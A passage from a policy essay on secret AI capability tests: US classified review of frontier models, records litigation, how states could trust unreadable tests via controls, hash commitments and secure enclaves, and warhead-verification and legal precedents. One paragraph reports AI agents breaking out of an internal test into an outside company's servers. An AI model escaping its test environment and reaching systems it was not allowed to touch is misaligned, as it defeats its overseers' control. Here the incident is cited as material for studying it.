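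Section 3 states that it authorises no mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly have blocked one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would permit it. This offers less protection than it seems to, because courts have nothing to rule on when a company agrees to a request.

More recent reporting suggests that the government has gone further in private. In early December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models, some of which could be the ones from June, or connect the rejections to scores on the classified test. But if he is right, officials are rejecting models under a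 policy that disclaims any power to refuse them.

A treaty could produce similar pressure. If the states that wrote an optional test also supplied other countries with AI chips or their best models, a country might submit to the test because it feared losing that supply.

### What outsiders can see

Before the order, the government's main testing body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that published some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

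CAISI had been losing influence for months. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted part of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

The White House finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. An unnamed official conceded that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

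Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the classified tests or the threshold. A state that accepted the need for secret test questions in an AI treaty could likewise ask to see only the procedures that surround them.

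The government's first response, which came within weeks, was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

The second response, on 30 October, contained no records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government did provide, which covered 30 withheld documents totaling 60 pages.

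| What the government withheld | Pages | Its legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order from 24 May, which it identified as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

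The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either the official who called the framework unclassified in August was wrong about at least part of it, or somebody classified it later. The listed messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners for covered models before they had finished writing the rules.

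### The reasons for secrecy

The government argues in its letter that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It adds that the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. This is a fair reason to withhold the names. An attacker could use them to learn who has an unusually good hacking tool and perhaps who is still waiting for one.

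According to the Wall Street Journal, officials stopped CAISI's reports because they were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei considers this sensible, and the government had an obvious reason not to announce in the summer that such a breakthrough might be possible. But he could not establish why the administration also hides its heavier scrutiny of models in general.

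None of these reasons justifies keeping the scheme's legal authority secret. A government can say which law it is acting under without revealing how to attack a computer. The order also gives no reason for classifying the tests themselves, and outsiders can write good tests of cyberattack ability without any secrets. One plausible reason is that the NSA bases its questions on its own methods of attack, or on classified systems, which publishing the questions would reveal. That would justify hiding the questions, and perhaps the scoring rules, but not the rest.

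Secrecy also makes the tests harder to improve. Protect Democracy cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent groups had published an analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Researchers trying to prevent a repeat could read both, but they could not find out whether the government's new review tests for the same failure, so they could not point out the gap if it doesn't.

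The American case suggests that secrecy can easily spread from test questions to everything else about the tests, including information no attacker could use. A treaty that allowed secret questions would probably need to list what its technical body must publish, because officials who can decide what to publish case by case have reasons to withhold too much.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

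Read strictly, the order gives the NSA's director only the decision about the threshold and leaves "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model is covered. Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe the director as responsible for both decisions.

The Federation, which scientists from the American atomic bomb project helped found, objects to this concentration of authority. If the same body writes a standard and checks models against it, no outside party with the right expertise can catch its errors, and the scheme loses credibility. The Federation also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether a company qualifies.

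It proposes to put an independent assessor between the developers and the agencies. The Defense Department would appoint some of the research centres that the federal government funds under long-term contracts. The Federation names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

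Officials with clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the Federation believes the extra time and cost would be manageable. Separately, the government's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each partner does.

The proposal limits the influence of AI companies well, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. It does less to limit the government's influence. The Federation sees the centres' existing work with the agencies responsible for the tests as an advantage, but a centre that criticised the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of the department that pays it. This arrangement may be good enough within one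 country, since an assessor with its own scientists and reputation could still catch honest mistakes. Under a treaty, cleared scientists from a rival state would be more convincing, because a foreign government would have little reason to see the assessor and the NSA as separate parties.

The Federation says less about the NSA's own interest in the models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA is already experimenting with a version of Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Under a separate directive from June, the intelligence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

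An agency in this position has a reason to set the threshold low, because a lower threshold covers more models, and developers may hand over each covered model up to a month before anyone else outside the company gets it. Nobody has shown that the NSA chose its threshold to gain early access, but people outside the government can't rule it out.

A treaty would make the problem worse. China, Russia and North Korea hold weapons secrets too, and their developers would be reluctant to submit unreleased models to testers from an agency that uses AI to search their countries' networks for security holes. American companies would be just as reluctant to submit theirs to Chinese testers. A treaty's testers would therefore need to be separate from any intelligence service, or at least unable to take the models away.

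### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it published those results in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter to the administration, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised this work for showing how the leading Chinese models compare with American ones and for finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models. The office asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as much of its research as possible.

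Budd's case for publication is partly about safety and partly about competition. He wants companies and researchers to be able to avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", and he presents the tests as part of a fight to keep America's lead in AI. Someone at DeepSeek could reasonably reply that a tester whose supporters talk like this has an interest in Chinese models doing badly. The results could still be correct, because a model can have serious security flaws even if the government that found them wanted to find them.

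The tester's motives matter less when the test is published and the model is openly released, because anyone, including DeepSeek's engineers, can run their own tests and argue in public about why the results differ. After the order in June, foreigners could still test DeepSeek's models, but they could no longer compare their results with CAISI's new ones. If American officials restrict a Chinese model because of an unpublished test, its developer will have no specific results to dispute.

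The same problem would affect a treaty that relied on the NSA. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the agency that protects American infrastructure accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one.) The accusation may well be true, but Beijing would find it hard to accept an accuser as a neutral judge of Chinese models.

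### How other governments have responded

Few governments have commented publicly on the classified tests. When Axios asked about the framework, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. Neither the order nor the White House has made clear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute needs access to advanced models to test them.

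A government that hopes for early access to American models has good reason to complain privately, if at all, so the silence should not be read as consent. Cooperation on defence has also continued. Ten days after the directive to Anthropic, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly called for swift action on how AI is changing cyber risk. All of those countries except the United States counted as foreign under the American ban.

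The ban seems to have worried other governments more than the secrecy of the tests did. Less than two weeks before the ban, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) treat the episode as a reminder of how far the rest of the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government" for the best AI. If progress stays fast and the leading American models pull further ahead, they expect Washington to restrict access more aggressively and allied governments to lobby for a privileged tier.

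Winter-Levy and colleagues find governments trying several ways to reduce this dependence. Some want to build national models, and others may pool their money to build a stronger one. Some are looking for a part of the AI supply chain that they control and the United States needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues think this leverage would be valuable in almost any future. A country that had it might also be able to bargain for a role in a treaty's testing, even if it had no weapons secrets to offer.

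A national model protects a country from losing access to an American model, but it is less useful against a treaty, because the treaty's secret test would apply to the national model too.

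## Trusting a test one cannot read

Suppose the treaty's technical body tells a government that the country's national model has reached the threshold on a secret nuclear test. The government cannot read the questions, and even if it could, its scientists might not be able to judge the answers. It still has to decide how much to trust the result. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, when patients should believe doctors and jurors should believe expert witnesses. Engineers have built tools that let outsiders check parts of a secret procedure.

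### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. They might know, for instance, that the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig thinks that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

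Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got a given number. By this standard, a government that could not have written a test itself can rationally rely on a weapons laboratory for it.

But Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He says these suspicions matter less between experts, who can check each other's arguments and expose a biased colleague. A state without weapons secrets cannot check a bomb designer's arguments, so it has good reason not to defer if it suspects bias, and the government that wrote the test may well be its competitor in AI.

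In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objected to Hardwig calling this reliance blind. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' opinions of the two experts' competence (including formal qualifications), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Secrecy weakens several of the ways a layperson can judge experts. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate without following it, if one expert answers every objection and the other cannot. Scientists can't hold that debate in public when the questions are classified. Qualifications also help less than usual, because the institutions that could vouch for a bomb designer belong to the same few governments that write the tests.

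Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Most people cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the right day and see whether the astronomers were right. Nuclear capability tests have no such easy check. If the treaty works, nobody will use a restricted model to build a bomb, so nobody will learn whether they could have. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, the mistake might be discovered only after a disaster. Cyberattack tests are easier to check, because a software company can often confirm that a weakness found by a model is real. A technical body with a good record on cyberattack tests would deserve some credit for honesty, though different scientists would be writing its nuclear tests.

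Laypeople often find it easier to discover an expert's interests than to judge the expert's claims. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader could use that fact without knowing anything about cancer. Similarly, a government can ask who would gain if its model were restricted, even if it knows nothing about bomb design.

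Agreement from other experts is harder to weigh. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In his analysis, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many of them there are, because a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent does not hold in general. For a treaty, how much the agreement adds matters more than whether the principle always holds, and a small calculation gives a rough idea.

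### An illustration of what agreement is worth

The numbers here are invented, and they describe no real test. A state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. An honest test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. After a verdict of "covered", Bayes' rule gives the state's new belief that the model is dangerous as

0.3 × *d* / (0.3 × *d* + 0.7 × *s*)

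where *d* is the chance of getting that verdict if the model is dangerous and *s* is the chance of getting it if the model is safe. For the honest test this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent.

If there is a 40 per cent chance that the author says "covered" about every model, then *d* is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94, and *s* is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46. A "covered" verdict then raises the state's belief to only 47 per cent.

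A rival government then writes its own test. This author also has a 40 per cent chance of being biased, but its bias would be towards saying "not covered" about every model. The rival therefore says "covered" only if it is honest, which gives a *d* of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and an *s* of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the two authors work independently, the state can multiply their figures together, and its belief rises to 89 per cent when both say "covered".

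Suppose instead that the two authors are allies, with a 40 per cent chance that both always say "covered" and a 60 per cent chance that neither does. Then *d* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.886, and *s* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.406. Their agreement raises the state's confidence to 48 per cent, barely more than one author's word would have done alone.

| Who says "covered" | Chance if dangerous (*d*) | Chance if safe (*s*) | State's belief afterwards |
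|---|---|---|---|
| An honest author | 0.900 | 0.100 | 79% |
| One author who may be biased towards "covered" | 0.940 | 0.460 | 47% |
| That author and a rival who may be biased the other way | 0.508 | 0.028 | 89% |
| Two authors who share one possible bias towards "covered" | 0.886 | 0.406 | 48% |
| Two authors with separate possible biases towards "covered" | 0.884 | 0.212 | 64% |

The last row shows that authors who lean the same way can still add some evidence, provided that one could be biased without the other. But agreement adds most when the authors' interests are opposed. Nearly all of the gain comes from the rival, whose verdict goes against its own interest. The rival's "covered" alone would have brought the state's confidence to 79 per cent, the same as an honest test. For the same reason, the state can fully believe an author who seems eager to restrict its model but says "not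 covered".

Whether two states have opposed interests depends on the model, so the releasing state would have to judge this case by case. If the United States and China would both be glad to see the universities' free model disappear, their agreement would leave the releasing state close to 48 per cent. Rivals might also agree to confirm each other's verdicts on third countries' models.

The calculation is crude because it assumes a cheat would say "covered" about every model. A competent cheat would lie only about the few models it cared about and be honest about the rest, which makes the cheating harder to detect.

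### Checks that do not require the questions

A state can learn a good deal about a secret test from how the test behaves. Nobody seems to have published a full set of such checks for an AI treaty, so the ones below draw on computer security and research on inspecting warheads.

The simplest check is to run the test again. A large change in the score of an unchanged model would show that the test was unreliable, or that somebody had interfered with it. Some variation is normal, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right would usually score between 61 and 79. If the threshold were 75, the same model could be covered after one run and exempt after the next. The parties would want to agree in advance on how many runs to average, which they can do without knowing the questions.

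#### Control models

A state could also submit models whose abilities it already knows. Suppose the state in the illustration first sends a small, old model that everybody agrees is harmless. An author who always says "covered" will say it of this model too, while an honest test has only a 10 per cent chance of flagging it. If the verdict is "not covered", the state can rule out that kind of bias, and a later "covered" verdict on its own model warrants the full 79 per cent confidence. If the verdict is "covered", the chance that the author is biased rises from 40 to 87 per cent.

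This works against an author who cheats selectively only if they can't tell which model is the control. States could submit all models without names, and occasionally send the same model twice under different countries' labels. If the "American" copy scored lower than the "Brazilian" one by more than normal variation, the parties would have good evidence of favouritism. The disguise would have to be thorough, because people can often guess a model's origin from its answers.

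Controls would also be useful for checking revisions. Each time the technical body replaces an outdated test, it could make the threshold stricter or more lenient without telling anyone. Running the same ten control models through the old and new versions would show whether the threshold had changed.

Ways of checking a test without reading it work much less well for the most dangerous capabilities. To check that a test detects a model that can design a bomb, somebody needs a model that they know can design one. A state without weapons secrets cannot supply such a model. In biology, it could at least retrain an open model on virology textbooks and see whether the score went up.

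#### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that they have not changed a document, without showing it to anyone now. The technical body would put the questions, answers and marking rules in a file, add random characters and run the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of letters and numbers. It would publish only that string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, and the random characters stop people from guessing the contents and checking their guesses. Changing even one word of the test would produce a completely different string.

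If the body publishes the string before a developer submits a model, it can't later rewrite the questions to catch that model. Two rival authors could commit to their verdicts in the same way and reveal them at the same moment, so neither could copy the other. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites similar earlier work in arms control on a cryptographic escrow for the declarations that states make under treaties.

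A commitment is of little use unless somebody eventually compares the string with the file. For a classified test, a person with a clearance or a computer that both sides trust would have to make the comparison.

### Secure computing

Such computers exist. They also address another worry of developers, who may not want to hand an unreleased model to a foreign government.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on secure enclaves, chips that keep their contents hidden even from the company that owns the computer. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that no other chip could have signed. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when it shuts down. It also produces a signed hash of all the software it is running. Most of that software is public, so anyone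 can rebuild it, compute the hash and confirm that the chip is running that software and nothing else.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the use of this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Both check the chip's signed hash to confirm that it is running this program, then send in their balances.

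Testing an AI model is harder because the data may not be the only secret: the developer may also want to hide how its model runs, and the tester how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its program, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send anything out of the enclave. Each side can then approve the other's program without reading all of it.

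#### The pilots

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the British AI institute took part in a first trial, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but it did not protect anything of value, because neither the model nor the questions were secret.

The pilots that Google announced in August 2026 used real secrets. AVERI, an institute that works on checking AI systems, tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts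 nor the model's responses. The enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computation.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government testers. The pilots are a good sign that two organisations with secrets, one of them a government institute, can use it. But a weapons laboratory would need far more convincing than MLCommons did, because the damage from a leaked question about bomb design would be permanent, while a leaked benchmark prompt is an inconvenience.

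#### Who has to trust whom

An enclave still requires trust. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat it by working together. In the pilots, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the testers were relying on the chip makers not to help Google read their prompts, which seems safe enough for a commercial benchmark.

Relying on the chips that Trask and colleagues describe is riskier between governments, because the chips come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. A Chinese or Brazilian official would have to assume that the US government could not compel an American chip maker and an American cloud company to cooperate. That is hard to assume after the directive that gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Trask and colleagues point out that the part of the system nobody can inspect is the same for every customer, so an operator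 can't vary it to target one victim. This gives some protection against sabotage aimed at one country, but less against a general flaw that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret.

Running the test again on chips from another country would make a false score much harder to arrange. But it would also give a second manufacturer a chance to steal the questions, so the states that wrote the test would probably refuse.

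*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes two alternatives to enclaves. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its input secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove that a test ran on the right model and at regular intervals during training. Such proof would help against a developer that submits a weakened model for testing and releases a stronger one.

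These methods suit automated tests best, because red-teaming and uplift trials require people to see the model's answers. Much of the best evidence about danger comes from uplift trials, so a treaty that required sealed computing for every test might protect its tests well but exclude that evidence.

The universities' model has no secret weights to protect, but an enclave would still help the releasing state. The state could compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the published one, and the hash of the test with the earlier commitment. If both matched, the state would know that this exact test, run on this exact model, produced this score. If the testers had first retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the enclave would have to record that step as well.

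### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Arms control inspectors have a harder version of this problem. An inspector who watches a state dismantle its warheads wants to know that they are real, but the state can't let the inspector learn how it built them. Britain and Norway have rehearsed such inspections together. Many proposals rely on an instrument that measures the warhead in detail but shows only a green or red light. The inspector worries that the state has rigged the instrument, and the state worries that it will reveal secrets. The instrument's electronics may contain millions of parts too small for either of them to check.

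In the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed verifying warheads without measuring the secret information. Their method is a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and in each pair she puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she did this. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob still doesn't know that number, because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets.

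*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a scheme in which a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and leaves an image on a set of detectors. Before the inspection, the host privately loads each set with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would leave. If the warhead is genuine, the image and the negative add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If it is a fake, the count is uneven.

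A dishonest host could prepare a false negative to match a fake warhead. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected item. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but that chance falls with each further round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

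#### The experiments

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with a covered arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. The seven detectors were filled with an emulsion in which neutrons leave bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. An arrangement identical to the reference gave counts scattered around the expected 1,191 bubbles. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, produced a difference that would arise by chance about once in eighty attempts. Philippe and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or more repetitions for such cases.

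Fast neutrons are poor at distinguishing between isotopes of the same element, which matters because a host might substitute poorer plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host adds a filter whose composition the inspector doesn't know, so the inspector can compare two objects but can't work out what either contains. They used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, and measurements of about five minutes exposed two wrong mixtures. A fake of the wrong shape passed when the beam hit it head-on but failed once they rotated it. Genuine objects passed at every angle.

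The newest experiment, reported in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used real uranium. It replaced the digital electronics with about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or take apart. The inspector sees only two counts, one at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one at an energy that it does not. The ratio between them was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The odds of so large a difference arising by chance are about one in a billion. Measurements of the genuine material on two days agreed closely, though Kowitt and colleagues left out other runs in which the neutron source was unstable.

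They also describe a way to check the equipment for hidden devices. The inspector supplies several identical instruments, and the host takes apart all but two. An inspector who rigs two of ten instruments has about a 2 per cent chance of getting both past the host.

According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled its nuclear weapons. A similar scheme for AI would therefore be based on laboratory work rather than established practice.

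### The empty container

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the zero-knowledge proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the procedure shows only that objects match each other. If the host never presented a real warhead, every object could pass and still be no different from "an empty container". The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they trust for some other reason.

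None of the checks described so far can establish a test's validity, meaning that it measures whether a model can help build a bomb. Repeat runs can establish that the test is reliable. Commitments and enclaves can establish its integrity, meaning that nobody changed the test and that it ran on the right model. But a quiz about the history of physics could give the same score every time, match its published hash and run perfectly in an enclave, and its scores would still be almost no evidence of whether a model can help build a bomb.

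The illustration assumes that an honest test is also valid, flagging 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. No enclave can supply those figures. If the test flagged half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, a "covered" verdict would leave the state's belief at 30 per cent, where it started, even if the test's author were honest. Rivals help less here than they do against bias, because two governments with opposed interests can still share a mistaken idea of what makes a model dangerous and so agree for the wrong reason. A wrong standard can also stay in use for decades while everyone applies it correctly, as the IAEA's significant quantity has.

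Outsiders can get some indirect evidence of whether a secret test is valid. They could run their own unclassified tests on twenty open models and compare the ranking with the secret test's. If the secret test put a weak old model near the top, they would be right to ask why. A moderate difference would prove little, because the secret test is supposed to measure something the open tests miss.

As in the example of Bob and the buckets, a state could also ask to see a random sample of the questions. The technical body would then retire those questions. Suppose 20 out of 200 questions were slanted against the state's model. A sample of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. This could work well for biology, where the state's own scientists could judge the questions. It fails for bomb design because any question in the sample might reveal a secret.

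For warheads, researchers have a reasonable idea of where to find a trustworthy reference. Engel and Danagoulian propose that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a weapon at random, because a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it depends on for its defence. Still, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the problem as open, because a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how the host handles its stockpile.

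The closest equivalent of the missile on duty for an AI test might be evidence that the states that wrote the test rely on it themselves. If the US government used the same test to decide which American models the public could download, it would have a strong reason to make sure that the test caught dangerous models, but less reason to worry about false alarms on foreign ones. A state whose model was flagged would still want someone who could read the questions, and who stood to lose from the verdict, to confirm that the questions were fair.

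## Contesting a decision based on secret material

If the releasing state has run every check it can and still thinks the ruling on the universities' model is wrong, it could argue that the test measures the wrong thing, that the testers ran it badly, that the threshold is in the wrong place, or that the technical body applied the test to some states' models but not to others. Nobody seems to have written rules for such an appeal, but nuclear inspectors, courts and the UN have all handled accusations based on evidence the accused could not see.

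### Four grounds of challenge

The hardest complaint to prove is that the test measures the wrong thing, because only someone who knows the secrets can judge questions about bomb design. The releasing state could still criticise the type of test. In the February 2026 biology trials, models helped novices far more with desk problems than with laboratory work. If the technical body has told the state that the nuclear test is a written quiz, the state can argue that a high score is weak evidence of danger.

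To complain that the testers ran the test badly, the state would need records of which version of the model they used, whether they retrained it, how many times they ran the test and how much the scores varied, none of which is a weapons secret.

The state can also dispute the threshold without seeing the secrets, because setting it is a political choice. It still needs to know the model's score and what that score implies, since a model reported only as having "reached the threshold" of 75 might have scored 76 or 98. But if the state agreed to the threshold before any model was tested, an appeal panel would be reluctant to change it for one unhappy member, and would probably consider only whether the technical body had applied it as written.

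To show that the technical body tested some states' models and spared others, the state needs a register of the models the body considered, with each developer's country and the outcome. Suppose twelve models do about equally well on open tests, six from secret-holding states and six from elsewhere, and the body gives the secret test to eight of them, including all six from elsewhere. If it had picked the eight at random, the chance of including all six would be about 3 per cent. The state could make this argument without seeing any of the test questions. The American records lawsuit suggests that officials would resist publishing such a register, so the treaty would have to require it.

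### Iran and the "alleged studies"

From 2005 the IAEA received intelligence documents, at first mainly from the United States, that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. They concerned a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose cone to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. Iran and the agency agreed a work plan in August 2007 that called these the "alleged studies". Iran promised to give its assessment once it received the documents.

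In 2008 the agency showed Iranian officials some of the material but did not give them copies of all of it. In May of that year it told its board that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to pass on copies. Iran complained that it could not answer an accusation without the originals. It called the documents forgeries and pointed out that papers supposedly from a secret military programme carried no secrecy markings.

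Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency until late 2009, had some sympathy with the complaint about access. He urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let him share more, and reported that their restrictions made it harder to discuss the evidence with Iran. In November 2011, under his successor, Yukiya Amano, the agency judged the information credible overall because it came from more than ten governments and the agency's own enquiries, and the accounts were broadly consistent.

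The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, found that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Its board closed the file that month, as part of carrying out the wider nuclear deal that Iran had reached with six powers in July.

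Iran had a reasonable complaint about procedure but, according to the agency's findings, was wrong about the substance. The same could be true of a state that contests a secret AI test. The dispute lasted eight years after the work plan, and no independent tribunal ruled on whether the documents were genuine.

The agency could not promise to disclose documents when other governments controlled the terms of their release. An AI treaty's technical body would face the same problem if it got its nuclear questions from the United States or Russia, so it would need to agree on a minimum level of disclosure when it accepted a test. One part of Iran's complaint would be easier to settle for AI, because publishing a hash of the questions in advance could show that nobody had invented them after seeing the model.

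### The Kadi cases

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union passed a regulation to do so.

Kadi challenged the regulation, and a lower European court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It reviewed only the European regulation, not the UN decision (Court of Justice of the European Communities, press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds*, 2008). It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, mainly because nobody had told him the evidence against him.

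The judges accepted that a government can freeze a person's money before explaining why, since someone who was warned could move it. But the government had to give its reasons as swiftly as possible. Because the freeze might still turn out to be justified, the judges left it in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the procedure.

The European Commission then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. The Commission itself had never seen any evidence beyond the summary. In July 2013 the court ruled for Kadi again, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) reports. The full judgment, which the legal database BAILII publishes, sets out rules that would suit a dispute over a secret test:

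- The authority must give the person at least the summary of reasons, and must consider the reply carefully and impartially.
- If the person challenges the reasons, the authority has to show that they are well founded. The person does not have to prove a negative.
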